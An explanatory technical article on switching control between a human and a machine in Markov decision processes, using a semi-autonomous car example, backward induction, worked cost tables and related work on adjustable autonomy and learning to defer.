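# Learning When to Switch Control Between a Human and a Machine in Markov Decision Processes

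## What does it mean to switch control between a human and a machine?

Many tasks run as a series of steps, and at each step either a person or a machine could choose what to do next. Switching control means deciding at each step which of them chooses. Researchers in machine learning study this problem using Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. They look for a rule that assigns control well even when nobody knows beforehand how good the person and the machine are.

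Suppose the software in a semi-autonomous car learned to drive on empty roads. On those roads it is nearly faultless and more reliable than a human driver, but in heavy traffic the human does better because the software has little experience there. Traffic varies along the route, so neither should drive the whole way, and the problem is to decide who should steer at each moment. Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022) used this car as their running example in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*. They argued that a machine that is not ready to drive alone can still be useful if it takes some of the actions and leaves the rest to a person, and that the two together may do better than either alone.

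### The car as a Markov decision process

The road is a grid of cells, three lanes wide, and the drive is a series of short steps. At every step the car moves one row forward, and the human or the machine, whichever has control, picks the lane.

The *state*, s, describes the situation on which the next decision is based. For the car, it lists the traffic level, what is under the car, and what is in the three cells it can reach next. For example, traffic might be light, with road under the car, a stone ahead to the left, another car straight ahead and grass ahead to the right. An *action*, a, is one of the options available to whoever has control, here steering left, steering right or going straight. The next state is uncertain because it includes cells from the row beyond, which is still unknown. The *transition probability* p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ after someone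 takes action a in state s.

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a cost for each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. If the past matters, the modeller has to include it in the state.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Each agent (a human or a machine that can have control) has its own policy, and p_d(a|s) is the probability that agent d takes action a in state s. It is a probability because an agent doesn't always act the same way in the same state, just as a driver doesn't always do the same thing in the same spot. A separate switching policy picks the agent for the next step based on the state, the step number and the agent who acted last: d_t = π_t(s_t, d_{t−1}). In driving, for example, the switching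 policy only chooses the driver, and that driver's own policy then determines what the car does.

One run of the task from start to finish is an *episode*, and its number of steps is the *horizon*, L. The *value* of a state under a given policy is the total cost to expect from that state until the end of the episode:

V_t(s) = E[c_t + c_{t+1} + … + c_L | s_t = s]

Here c_t is the cost at step t, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The value is also called the "cost-to-go". With switching, it also depends on who acted last, because changing who is in control adds a cost. Lower values are better here. Other researchers count rewards instead of costs, which makes higher values better, but the reasoning is the same.

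### Why a sequence is harder than separate decisions

Giving each step to whichever agent is likely to do better at that step can fail, as a small example shows. The costs come from the simulated drive of Balazadeh and colleagues (0 for a cell of road, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone, 10 for another car), but the layout is invented. The car starts in the middle lane, and the state covers two rows ahead.

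| | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next row | road (0) | grass (2) | car (10) |
| Row after that | car (10) | stone (4) | road (0) |

The machine would steer left onto clear road, while the human would drive straight over the grass. A rule that compares only the next cell gives control to the machine, because clear road has a cost of 0 and grass has a cost of 2. But from the left lane the car can reach only the left and middle cells of the following row, where the best option is the stone, which brings the total cost to 4. From the grass, the car can steer right onto clear road, for a total of 2. Switching to the human one step later would not help, because no driver can do better than the stone from the left lane.

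One mistake can also lead to more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly mistakes can accumulate in imitation learning, where a machine learns to copy an expert's choices. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Over L separate decisions, it would make Lε mistakes on average, but over a sequence of L decisions the average can reach L²ε. With L = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.1 mistakes for separate decisions and up to 10 for a sequence. The number can grow this much because, after its first error, the copy may reach states that the expert never visited and that it has learned nothing about. L²ε is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the sequence's length.

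The extra cost of a learner's mistakes depends on how well the expert could recover from them. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost-to-go if the expert makes every choice after it. For a learner that errs at rate ε in the states its own driving leads to, Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uLε. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to L. If the expert cannot recover, u may grow in proportion to L, which makes the bound quadratic in L again. Their theorem is about copying an expert, not switching control, but u matters for switching too, because handing control to the human after the machine makes a mistake helps only as far as the human can undo it.

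Timing therefore becomes part of the decision. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) makes this point about medical treatment, where a program may recommend keeping a patient on pills while the doctor would switch to an injection. Handing over too late may cause irreversible harm, and handing over too early uses up the doctor's time. The method compares handing over now with handing over one step later, including the further handovers that may follow in either case. It hands over now if the probability that this is better, minus a fixed penalty for involving the doctor, exceeds a chosen threshold.

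### What a switching method should deliver

Balazadeh and colleagues set four requirements. The first is that each agent's share of control must be adjustable, because the workload a person can tolerate varies by application. For example, a commuter may be content to steer for half the journey, while a driver at the end of a night shift should perhaps steer for very little of it.

The method should also keep the number of switches low. Over ten steps, a human who drives the first five and then hands over has the same share of control as one who drives every other step, but the first pattern has one switch and the second has nine. Each switch adds to the human's mental load, so if two patterns have equal shares of control and equal performance, the method should prefer the one with fewer switches. The model represents both requirements as penalties, one for having a given agent in control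 and one for switching agents.

The other two concern what the method has to learn. Human abilities vary widely, and the carmaker does not know in advance how a particular buyer drives, so the method must work with agents whose policies are unknown and adapt to them. It should also keep what it learns about the agents separate from what it learns about the environment. A carmaker that collects data from a million drivers sees a million different policies, p_d(a|s), but the environment, p(s′|s, a), is much the same for all of them. If the two are learned separately, the next customer's car can start with the estimate of p(s′|s, a) from earlier cars' data and has only the new driver's policy to learn. If they are mixed into a single estimate of "what happens when this person has the wheel", almost none of it carries over to the next driver.

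### Adjustable autonomy

Roboticists and designers of multi-agent systems have studied when to transfer control since the 1990s, under the name adjustable autonomy. Systems with adjustable autonomy vary how much they decide for themselves and pass other decisions to someone else, usually a person. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) described whether and when to transfer control as arguably the fundamental research problem of the field. Some earlier systems transferred control when the expected benefit was positive, others when the machine was uncertain or when a mistake by the machine could do serious harm.

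Scerri and his colleagues learned what was wrong with simple rules from a system they used themselves. Electric Elves was a team of software assistants at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch. In an early version, Friday learned from its user's past answers when to ask and when to act alone. If it asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then made Friday act by itself after five minutes without a reply. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

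The failures all occurred because the program committed to one transfer of control without considering what would follow. The researchers replaced the rules with plans that could move control back and forth (ask the user, wait a while, postpone the meeting, ask again, decide alone). They used Markov decision processes to choose among the plans because these represent costs and uncertainty explicitly and allow planning several steps ahead. They reported that the new version made consistently sensible choices over months of daily use. Friday's plan ended once somebody made the decision, whereas driving a car requires a new action, and a new choice of who should act, at every step.

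The field has since grown large. In *Adjustable autonomy*, Mostafa, Ahmad and Mustapha (2019) reviewed 171 papers and examined 78 of them in detail. Balazadeh and colleagues place their work in this tradition. They claim to add an algorithm with proven guarantees for the case where both the agents' policies and the environment's behaviour are unknown.

### Learning to defer

A separate line of work grew out of classification, where a program assigns a label to each case it receives. Since the 1950s statisticians have studied classifiers that may give no answer when their uncertainty is high. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that someone else usually has to decide those cases, and that person may be better or worse than the program. Their example is a program that detects melanoma but does badly on the kind without pigment. If the program uses only its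 own uncertainty, it passes those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer. They gave the name "learning to defer" to training a system to take the other decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses into account. The mathematical change is small. The older methods add a constant penalty for each case passed on, while theirs adds the loss the human actually incurs on that case.

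For a single prediction the best rule is short. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, state it for the case where every error counts the same. Given the features x of a case, pass it to the human if

P(human is correct | x) > max_y P(y | x)

The right-hand side is the probability of the most likely label y, which is the highest chance of being correct that any program could have from x alone. A human can exceed this probability only by knowing something that x leaves out. Similarly, in online moderation, a model often removes clearly forbidden posts while people judge the ambiguous ones, where cultural context matters.

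This rule does not depend on the next state. It works for a queue of X-rays, because the label on one image does not change which image comes next, but it fails on the two rows of road above for the same reason the obvious rule did. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) still lists deferral in sequential tasks as a separate extension of the framework, and says that most methods assume the expert's reliability is constant over time.

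### Who starts the switch

An algorithm can assign control or the human can take it, and adjustable autonomy includes both. Mostafa and colleagues cite work on a robot that starts the switch itself, based on a measure of its own confidence, and on a scheme that leaves the choice to the user. Users of Electric Elves sometimes wanted to make sure that particular decisions came to them, and Scerri and colleagues added constraints that let a user forbid or require an action.

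The algorithm that assigns control may also be one of the two parties. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models shared a maze with a person and decided at each turn which of the two would move. Three of the four models could solve the maze alone almost every time. They nearly always made the move themselves when the human's route was no shorter than theirs, but involved the human on roughly 80% of first turns when it was shorter. The fourth model, a weak solver, did not make this distinction. The human participants were four of the paper's own authors, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the public would fare.

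In the model of Balazadeh and colleagues, only a switching policy, separate from both the human and the machine, can move control between them. They acknowledge that it may sometimes be better to let a human operator switch, but they leave that case out, along with differences in reaction time between people and machines. The model therefore does not cover a driver who grabs the wheel because she has seen a child near the kerb, even though her action would give the system information missing from its description of the state.

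## How is the best switching policy found when both agents are known?

If the carmaker knows how the human drives, p_H(a|s), how the machine drives, p_M(a|s), and how the state of the road changes after each action, p(s′|s, a), it can calculate the best switching policy without learning anything more. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the 2022 paper, treated this case first, for a human whose policy is known.

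The calculation uses the human's policy only to compute two averages, the expected cost of the current step and the expected cost of all later steps. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues note that a carmaker could estimate both from records of a driver's past journeys, without building a model of the driver. Those records would have to include the states in which a handover is likely, some of which, such as near-collisions, are rare.

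### The cost of an episode

Balazadeh and colleagues add up three costs at every step:

c = Σ_{t=1…L} [ c_e(s_t, a_t) + c_c(d_t) + c_x(d_t, d_{t−1}) ]

The environment cost c_e(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, whichever agent takes it. The control cost c_c(d) is the cost of having agent d in control for one step. It represents effort and attention for a human, and may be zero for a machine. The switching cost c_x(d_t, d_{t−1}) is the cost of passing control from the previous step's agent, d_{t−1}, to the current one, d_t. At the first step, the previous agent d_0 is the one in control when the episode starts.

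In some of Balazadeh and colleagues' simulated drives, the human's control cost was 0.2 per step, the machine's was 0 and each switch cost 0.1. Suppose the machine drives over two cells of road, then the human takes over and crosses one cell of grass (cost 2) and one of road. The first two steps cost 0, the third costs 2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.3 and the fourth costs 0.2, for a total of 2.5. With these values, one cell of grass adds as much cost as ten steps of human control. The user of the method must decide whether that ratio is sensible, because Balazadeh and colleagues leave all three cost functions to the application. Every result below depends on those functions.

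The switching cost c_x has two arguments, so switching to the human can have a different cost from switching to the machine. Taking the wheel at short notice probably demands more of a driver than letting go of it. Mathematicians who study switching between operating modes, such as running a power plant or shutting it down, usually impose two conditions on these costs, which Martyr (2014) states in *Dynamic programming for discrete-time finite horizon optimal switching problems*. Staying in the same mode costs nothing, and going from one mode to another through a third always costs more than going directly. If a car can be controlled by its software, a remote operator or the driver, the second condition means that a handover from the software to the driver can't be made less costly by going through the remote operator. Together, the conditions also mean that switching away and straight back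 always has a positive total cost, even if one of the two switches has a negative cost, which Martyr allows. A negative cost rewards switching, so a company that wants its drivers to stay in practice could use one for handovers to the human.

The best switching policy is the one with the lowest expected total cost, averaged over what can happen on the road and what the two agents might do.

### Why the previous controller belongs in the state

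When switching has a cost, the cost of choosing the human depends on whether the human is already driving. The state must therefore include the previous agent as well as the traffic and the cells ahead, so the switching problem uses the pair (s, d⁻), where d⁻ is the agent who acted at the previous step.

Adding d⁻ to the state doubles the number of states for a team of two, but it also lets the model represent a driver who drives differently just after taking over. Balazadeh and colleagues assume for simplicity that switching does not change how an agent acts, but they note that their theory still holds if an agent's policy also depends on who acted before. The human would then have one set of action probabilities for the first step after a handover and another for later steps. For a driver who needs several steps to settle in, the state would have to include more history, such as the number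 of steps since the last switch.

### The ordinary model and the two-layer model

With (s, d⁻) as the state, switching fits an ordinary Markov decision process in which the only choice is an agent. If the policy chooses agent d, the next state is (s′, d) with probability

P(s′, d | s, d⁻) = Σ_a p_d(a|s) · p(s′|s, a)

and the expected cost of the step is

c_c(d) + c_x(d, d⁻) + Σ_a p_d(a|s) · c_e(s, a)

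Both formulas average over the action, so the model treats the choice of agent as if it were itself an action. Choosing the human in a given state leads to some next state, without specifying what the human did in between.

The *two-layer Markov decision process* of Balazadeh and colleagues divides the same step in two. In the first layer, the switching policy picks agent d, which adds a cost of c_c(d) + c_x(d, d⁻), and d takes action a with probability p_d(a|s). The process is then in an intermediate state (s, a), where the action is fixed but the next state is not yet determined. In the second layer, the action adds a cost of c_e(s, a), and the next state is (s′, d) with probability p(s′|s, a).

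An invented example shows what the intermediate state adds. On an icy bend, braking leads to a skid with probability 0.5 and coasting with probability 0.1. A driver who brakes 30% of the time and otherwise coasts skids with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. The ordinary model contains only the 0.22, which isn't enough to calculate the skid probability of a second driver who brakes 80% of the time. The two-layer model also contains the 0.5 and the 0.1, so it gives the second driver's skid probability, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, without new observations of ice.

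When everything is known, each switching policy has the same expected cost in both models, so the split does not change which policy is best. The split helps when the probabilities have to be learned from data.

The split assumes that the road's response depends only on the action, not on who took it. *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, by Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, drops this assumption. A manager delegates each step to one of several agents, which may move through the same states in different ways. In the test environment, a grid maze, one agent moves one cell per time step while others move two or three. The manager observes only which agent it chose and where the team ended up, not the individual actions, so each agent has its own transition probabilities, averaged over its actions as in the ordinary model above.

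Their value function depends only on the state s, not on d⁻, the agent that acted before. The manager's reward can include a penalty for using a particular agent, but it does not penalize switching because it has no term for the previous agent. This one-layer model is the natural choice for a team whose members share only the states they pass through. To penalize switches, a modeller would have to add d⁻ to this model too.

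### Working backwards from the last step

*Backward induction* finds the best switching policy without listing all policies and comparing their costs. It starts at the last step, where the choice has no later consequences, then uses the answers there to settle the step before, and so on back to the start. With two traffic levels, two possible previous controllers and three steps, a policy consists of 12 entries, each "human" or "machine", which makes 2¹² = 4,096 possible policies. Backward induction finds the best one with only 12 comparisons.

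Let v_t(s, d⁻) be the lowest expected cost from step t to the end. After the last step there is nothing left to pay, so v_{L+1} = 0 everywhere. For every earlier step,

v_t(s, d⁻) = min_d { c_c(d) + c_x(d, d⁻) + Σ_a p_d(a|s) · [ c_e(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) · v_{t+1}(s′, d) ] }

The innermost sum is the average cost of everything after this step. It contains v_{t+1}(s′, d) because the agent chosen now, d, will be the previous controller at the next step. The square brackets add the environment cost of the action, and the sum over a averages the result over the actions agent d might take. The two terms at the front are the costs of control and of switching. The best choice at (s, d⁻) is the agent that minimizes the total.

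After step t, no plan can do better on average than the best plan from the state it reaches, so every plan's expected total cost is at least the right-hand side. A plan attains this bound if it picks the minimising agent at step t and follows the best plan afterwards, which proves the equality.

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues allowed the switching policy to pick an agent at random, but the best policy doesn't need to, because the average of two costs is never lower than the smaller one. In their version, the machine gets control if its cost-to-go is strictly lower than the human's, so the human gets control when the two are equal.

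For a team of two, the recursion reduces to a simple rule. Let Q_t(s, d) be the expected cost from step t on if agent d acts now and the best switching follows, leaving out any switching cost at step t itself. Call the difference

G_t(s) = Q_t(s, M) − Q_t(s, H)

the human's advantage. If the machine has control, handing over to the human pays when G_t(s) is greater than c_x(H, M). If the human has control, handing back pays when G_t(s) is below −c_x(M, H). Anywhere between these two limits, whoever has control should keep it. With free switching the band has zero width and the agent with the lower cost-to-go always takes over.

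The work grows with the number of entries in the table. The simulated drives of 2022 have roughly 1,900 states, so with two possible previous controllers and ten steps, the table has about 37,500 entries, which a computer can handle easily. But every additional sensor reading multiplies the number of states, so the exact method soon becomes impractical for richer descriptions of the road.

### A worked example with two traffic levels

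This constructed example is small enough to check by hand. Traffic is either clear or heavy, and between steps it changes with probability 0.2, whatever the driver does. The drive lasts three steps and starts in clear traffic with the machine in control. Including control costs, the machine costs 0 per step in clear traffic and 3 in heavy traffic, while the human costs 1.2 per step in either. Each switch, in either direction, costs 1.

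At step 3 only the immediate costs count. In heavy traffic with the machine in control, for example, the machine would cost 3 and the human 1.2 + 1 = 2.2, so handing over is better. At step 2 the expected cost of step 3 is added. If the machine drives in clear traffic at step 2, then step 3 costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 2.2 with probability 0.2, which is 0.44 on average. The full table for c_x = 1 is:

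| Step | Traffic | Had control | Cost if machine acts | Cost if human acts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | clear | machine | 0 | 2.2 | machine |
| 3 | clear | human | 1 | 1.2 | machine |
| 3 | heavy | machine | 3 | 2.2 | human |
| 3 | heavy | human | 4 | 1.2 | human |
| 2 | clear | machine | 0.44 | 3.24 | machine |
| 2 | clear | human | 1.44 | 2.24 | machine |
| 2 | heavy | machine | 4.76 | 3.36 | human |
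| 2 | heavy | human | 5.76 | 2.36 | human |
| 1 | clear | machine | 1.024 | 3.824 | machine |

The best policy therefore has an expected cost of 1.024. If the machine drove alone, it would incur a cost of 3 whenever traffic is heavy. Traffic is heavy with probability 0.2 at step 2 and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 at step 3, so the machine's expected cost is 3 × 0.52 = 1.56. The human's expected cost alone would be 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, plus 1 for the first switch, or 4.6. The best policy's expected cost is about a third lower than the machine's.

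At this price the best choice depends only on the traffic: machine when clear, human when heavy. The previous controller affects what each row costs but never who should drive. That changes when the price of a switch rises to 2:

| Step | Traffic | Had control | Cost if machine acts | Cost if human acts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | clear | machine | 0 | 3.2 | machine |
| 3 | clear | human | 2 | 1.2 | human |
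| 3 | heavy | machine | 3 | 3.2 | machine |
| 3 | heavy | human | 5 | 1.2 | human |
| 2 | clear | machine | 0.6 | 4.4 | machine |
| 2 | clear | human | 2.6 | 2.4 | human |
| 2 | heavy | machine | 5.4 | 4.4 | human |
| 2 | heavy | human | 7.4 | 2.4 | human |
| 1 | clear | machine | 1.36 | 5.6 | machine |

The best policy now has a cost of 1.36. In clear traffic at step 2, whoever has control keeps it. If the human is driving, switching to the machine would lower the remaining cost by 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, but the switch itself would cost 2. A drive that began in heavy traffic with the human at the wheel could reach this row. From the clear start, the same situation can arise one step later. If traffic turns heavy at step 2, the human takes over, and if it clears at step 3, the human keeps driving to the end.

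In heavy traffic, the best policy depends on the time remaining. When the machine is in control, the policy hands over to the human at step 2 but not at step 3. At step 3, the human saves 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, which is less than the switching cost of 2. At step 2, the human saves the same 1.8 immediately and an expected 1.2 at step 3, where the expected cost is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for the machine and 1.2 for the human. The total expected saving is 3, which exceeds the switching cost. A rule that considered only the immediate saving would never hand over at this switching cost.

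From this start, switching no longer lowers the total cost once c_x reaches 3. At that value, a handover to the human in heavy traffic at step 2 just breaks even, and the best policy has a cost of 1.56, the same as the machine alone. Adding a fourth step would raise the threshold to 3.84, because the human would have one more step in which to offset the switching cost. Shorter spells of heavy traffic would lower the threshold, to 2.1 if heavy traffic lasted into the next step with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8.

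The second table also shows why the state needs to include the previous controller. In clear traffic at step 3, whichever agent already has control should keep it. A rule based only on the traffic and the step number has to choose the same agent in both cases. From this start, the best such rule has a cost of 1.424 instead of 1.36.

Avoiding switches near the end of an episode is correct if the journey also ends there. But if the modeller has split a long journey into short episodes for convenience, the policy would wrongly avoid handovers before each split, even though the driving continues. Martyr includes a final reward that depends on the mode in which the process ends. A similar reward at the end of each episode could represent the value of having the right agent in control when the next episode begins.

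### Persistence of control

When a switching penalty keeps control with the current agent, the policy shows *hysteresis*, meaning that the best choice depends on the system's previous state as well as its current one. Operations researchers studied hysteresis in queues long before anyone applied it to human-machine teams. A shop manager might open a second till when eight customers are waiting and close it when only three are left. With five waiting, the manager leaves the second till as it is, whether open or closed.

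*M/M/1 Queueing Decision Processes with Monotone Hysteretic Optimal Policies* makes this precise for a single-server queue. Whenever the queue length changes, a decision-maker may choose new arrival and service rates, at a cost that depends on both the old rates and the new ones. Under certain conditions on the costs, a policy like the shop manager's is optimal. *Decision Processes with Monotone Hysteretic Policies* concludes that when changing the service level has a cost, the best level depends on the current one, so the state must include the current level, just as it must include the previous controller when switching control has a cost. *M/M/1 Queues with Switching Costs and Hysteretic Optimal Control* derives conditions on the costs that apply both when future costs are discounted and when only the long-run average matters.

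Xia and Yao (2026) consider when it is best never to switch, working in continuous time. Their paper, *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, models a quantity that fluctuates randomly around a level to which it keeps returning, such as customers' goodwill towards an advertised product. An expensive advertising mode raises that level, a cheap mode lowers it, and each change of mode has a fixed cost. The best policy either stays in one mode forever, possibly after a single switch at the start, or uses two thresholds, switching to the expensive mode when goodwill rises to u and to the cheap mode when it falls to a lower value d. Which form is best depends on how the profit from always using the expensive mode compares with the profit from always using the cheap one.

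This is the same band of inaction as the one around G_t(s) in the team of two, except that Xia and Yao's problem has no final date, so their thresholds are constant. In an episode of fixed length, the human's advantage in the same traffic changes with the number of steps left. In the worked example with c_x = 2, the advantage in heavy traffic is 3 at step 2 and 1.8 at step 3, while the limits of the band stay at 2 and −2.

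Xia and Yao also separate problems in which the mode affects only the reward from harder ones in which it affects how the state changes. The traffic example is of the first kind, because the traffic takes the same course whoever drives. The car on the three-lane grid is of the second, because the driver's choice of lane determines which cells come next. Backward induction handles both in the same way, but an argument like the one above, where the saving from a handover is the sum of the differences in cost over the remaining steps, works only for the first kind.

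### How the two prices change who drives

The control cost and the switching cost affect the best policy differently. At the last step, raising the human's control cost lowers the human's advantage by the same amount, which favours the machine. Raising the switching cost doesn't change that advantage, but it widens the range of advantages over which the current agent keeps control, and this can favour either agent.

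In the traffic example, suppose that the human's cost of 1.2 per step consists of 0.8 in environment cost and 0.4 in control cost. The table gives the averages per drive under the best policy, first for different switching costs and then for different control costs.

| Human's control cost | Switching cost | Steps driven by human | Switches | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.624 |
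| 0.4 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1.024 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 1.212 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.864 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.476 |
| 1.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.56 |

As the switching cost rises from 0 to 3.5, the number of switches never increases, but the human's share of the driving first grows and then shrinks. At a switching cost of 1.5, returning control to the machine when traffic clears costs more than letting the human finish the drive, so the human drives more than when the switching cost is 0. As the cost of human control rises, the human's share falls from 0.56 to 0, while the number of switches first rises from 0.36 to 0.40. Once that cost is high enough, the best policy returns control to the machine as soon as the road is clear, which takes an extra switch.

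In every problem of this kind, raising the control cost of the human never increases the expected number of steps that the human drives under the best policy. Let h be that number under the best policy at one control cost, and h′ the number under the best policy when the control cost is higher by Δ. The first policy's total expected cost is no higher than the second's at the lower control cost, and the second's is no higher than the first's at the higher control cost. Adding the two inequalities leaves Δ · (h′ − h) ≤ 0, so h′ cannot exceed h. The same argument shows that a higher switching cost never increases the expected number of switches. There is no such guarantee for how the control cost affects the number of switches, or how the switching cost affects the number of steps the human drives, so a designer who wants to reduce the driver's workload cannot rely on a higher switching cost.

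The published simulations offer limited support for this. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues computed the best policies for short drives with known agents, whose roles were the reverse of those in the later paper. Their simulated human judged the road better than the machine did, but when another car was within reach, she panicked and steered into it with probability 0.4. On roads without traffic, the best policy gave the human control most of the time unless the penalty for human control was too high. When there was a risk of collision, it gave control to the machine.

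They also varied the human's skill by adding noise to her judgement of the cells ahead. As her skill fell, the best policy gave her less control and switched less often. With both penalties above zero, it stopped using her entirely once her noise level reached 3, although the machine's was 4. Her judgement was still slightly better than the machine's, but she panicked near other cars, and the small remaining benefit of involving her was less than the penalty for doing so.

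In the 2022 simulations, where the human is the better driver in heavy traffic, Balazadeh and colleagues compared drives with no control or switching cost to drives with a control cost of 0.2 and a switching cost of 0.1. The algorithm switched to the human more often in heavy traffic when both costs were zero. Because they changed both costs at once, the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to each.

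### A price per step or a fixed budget

Limits on human work often cap total hours. Balazadeh and colleagues illustrate a tolerable load with an EU regulation that limits how many hours lorry and coach drivers may drive. Their model instead applies a penalty for each step of human control, which can lead to different decisions than a cap would.

A penalty affects how many steps the human drives on average, but it doesn't limit the number in any single drive. In the traffic example with c_x = 1, the human drives 0.52 steps on average, with no steps in 64% of drives, one in 20% and two in 16%. If a rule allows at most one human step per drive, the best policy under these penalties breaks it in 16% of drives. Raising the penalty makes such drives rarer, but only by making human control less favorable in every situation.

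To enforce a strict limit on human steps, the state must include the number of steps left as a third component, alongside s and d⁻. The recursion is the same, except that the human is unavailable once this number reaches zero. A limit of B steps makes the table B + 1 times as large.

If the human is limited to at most one step and all other costs stay the same, the cost of the best policy in the example rises from 1.024 to 1.304. The machine now keeps control when traffic turns heavy at step 2. Switching to the human then would use up her only step, and the machine would have to take over again at step 3, probably in heavy traffic and with another switching cost, for an expected total cost of 5.6. Waiting, and switching to the human at step 3 only if traffic is still heavy, has an expected cost of 4.76. If switching were free, these costs would be 3.6 and 3.96, so the best policy would switch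 to the human at step 2, when she is certain to be needed.

A looser kind of budget limits only the average human workload over many drives. For example, an employer might have a fixed number of paid hours for a whole fleet. The designer can raise the human's control cost until the average workload fits the budget, but may not be able to match the budget exactly, because the workload changes only when the best policy does and so falls in jumps. In the example with c_x = 1, the average drops from 0.36 steps to 0 when the human's control cost passes about 1.53, so no control cost produces an average of 0.3.

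At the human control cost where the jump occurs, the policies on either side of the jump are equally good, and mixing them at random meets the budget exactly. On each drive, the car uses the policy with 0.36 human steps with probability 5/6, and otherwise the machine drives alone. With the human's control cost back at 0.4, this mixture has an expected cost of 1.22, the lowest possible for an average of 0.3 human steps. Choosing between policies at random can therefore be part of the best policy when the human's time is limited on average, although it never helps when the only aim is to minimise total cost.

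## When does switching beat the human alone and the machine alone?

The best switching policy is never worse than the better of the two agents, but it may leave the machine in control the whole time. Whether a team does strictly better depends on the situations in which each agent performs well and on the penalty for switching. A policy that is still being learned can do worse than both agents, and it needs enough episodes to make up for its early mistakes.

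### Never worse than the better agent

"Always human" and "always machine" are themselves switching policies that give control to the same agent every time. The best switching policy has the lowest expected cost of all switching policies, so its expected cost is no higher than that of either agent alone. This holds however good or bad the agents are, provided that people act the same in a team as they do alone.

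The comparison is fair only if the switching policy and the single agent it is compared with start with the same agent in control. Suppose the human costs 0 per step, the machine costs 2 per step and a switch costs 1. If the machine starts in control, the best policy switches to the human immediately, for a total cost of 1. A human who drives from the start has a total cost of 0, which is lower than the best policy can achieve when the machine starts in control.

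The guarantee also covers only the total cost. Suppose that each step has an environment cost of 0.5 and a control cost of 1 when the human drives, and an environment cost of 1 and no control cost when the machine drives. The best policy always lets the machine drive, because its total cost per step is 1 rather than 1.5. But this doubles the environment cost compared to the human alone, which would mean twice as many collisions if that cost stands for collisions. A designer who wants a team at least as safe as the human has to compare the environment costs separately.

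### When the best policy is strictly better

Let b be the better agent, and suppose it has control at the start. Let V^b_t(s) be the expected cost from step t on if b keeps control to the end. Handing over to another agent d in state s, and continuing with the best switching from there, costs c_x(d, b) + Q_t(s, d), where Q_t is the cost-to-go of the previous section. The saving from a handover is therefore

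S_t(s) = V^b_t(s) − min_{d≠b} [ c_x(d, b) + Q_t(s, d) ]

The best switching policy is strictly better than b alone exactly when b alone has a positive probability of reaching some state s at some step t where S_t(s) > 0.

To see that this is enough, suppose b alone reaches such a state s at step t with probability q. One policy lets b drive, hands over only in s at step t, and then continues optimally. This policy lowers the expected cost by S_t(s) on drives that reach s at step t and matches b alone on all others. Its overall expected cost is therefore lower than that of b alone by q · S_t(s), and the best policy does at least as well.

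To see that it is necessary, follow the best policy until the first time it picks someone other than b. Up to that moment b has done all the driving, so b alone could have reached the same state at the same step. Drives on which the policy never picks anyone else cost the same as b alone. The whole difference therefore comes from the first handovers:

V^b_1(s_1) − v_1(s_1, b) = Σ_{t,s} P(first handover at step t in state s) · S_t(s)

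If the left-hand side is positive, at least one term on the right must be positive, and b alone reaches the state in that term. (If the other agent has control at the start, the first departure from "always b" may be to leave control where it is at step 1, and the same argument applies.)

The formula also gives the gap between the better agent and the best policy. In the traffic example with c_x = 1, traffic turns heavy at step 2 with probability 0.2. From then to the end, the machine alone would cost 5.4 and handing over would cost 3.36, so the handover saves 2.04. Traffic first turns heavy at step 3 with probability 0.16, and a handover then saves 0.8. The gap is 0.2 × 2.04 + 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.536. With c_x = 2, only the handover at step 2 still reduces the cost. It saves 1, so the gap is 0.20.

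### When switching cannot help

Switching gains nothing if one agent is at least as good everywhere, but comparing the agents' remaining costs when each acts alone isn't enough to establish this. Suppose a drive has two steps. The machine's costs are 1 and then 0, and the human's are 0 and then 5. The machine alone has the lower remaining cost at both steps (1 against 5, then 0 against 5). But if the machine starts in control, letting the human take the first step and then switching back incurs only the cost of the two switches. This is less than the machine's total of 1 if each switch costs less than 0.5.

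The right test compares, in every state, letting b take the next step with letting the other agent take it. In both cases b acts from then on, and switching costs are left out. If the other agent's step never leads to a lower total cost, backward induction shows that b alone is the best policy when switching is free. Adding a cost for each switch can only make the alternatives worse.

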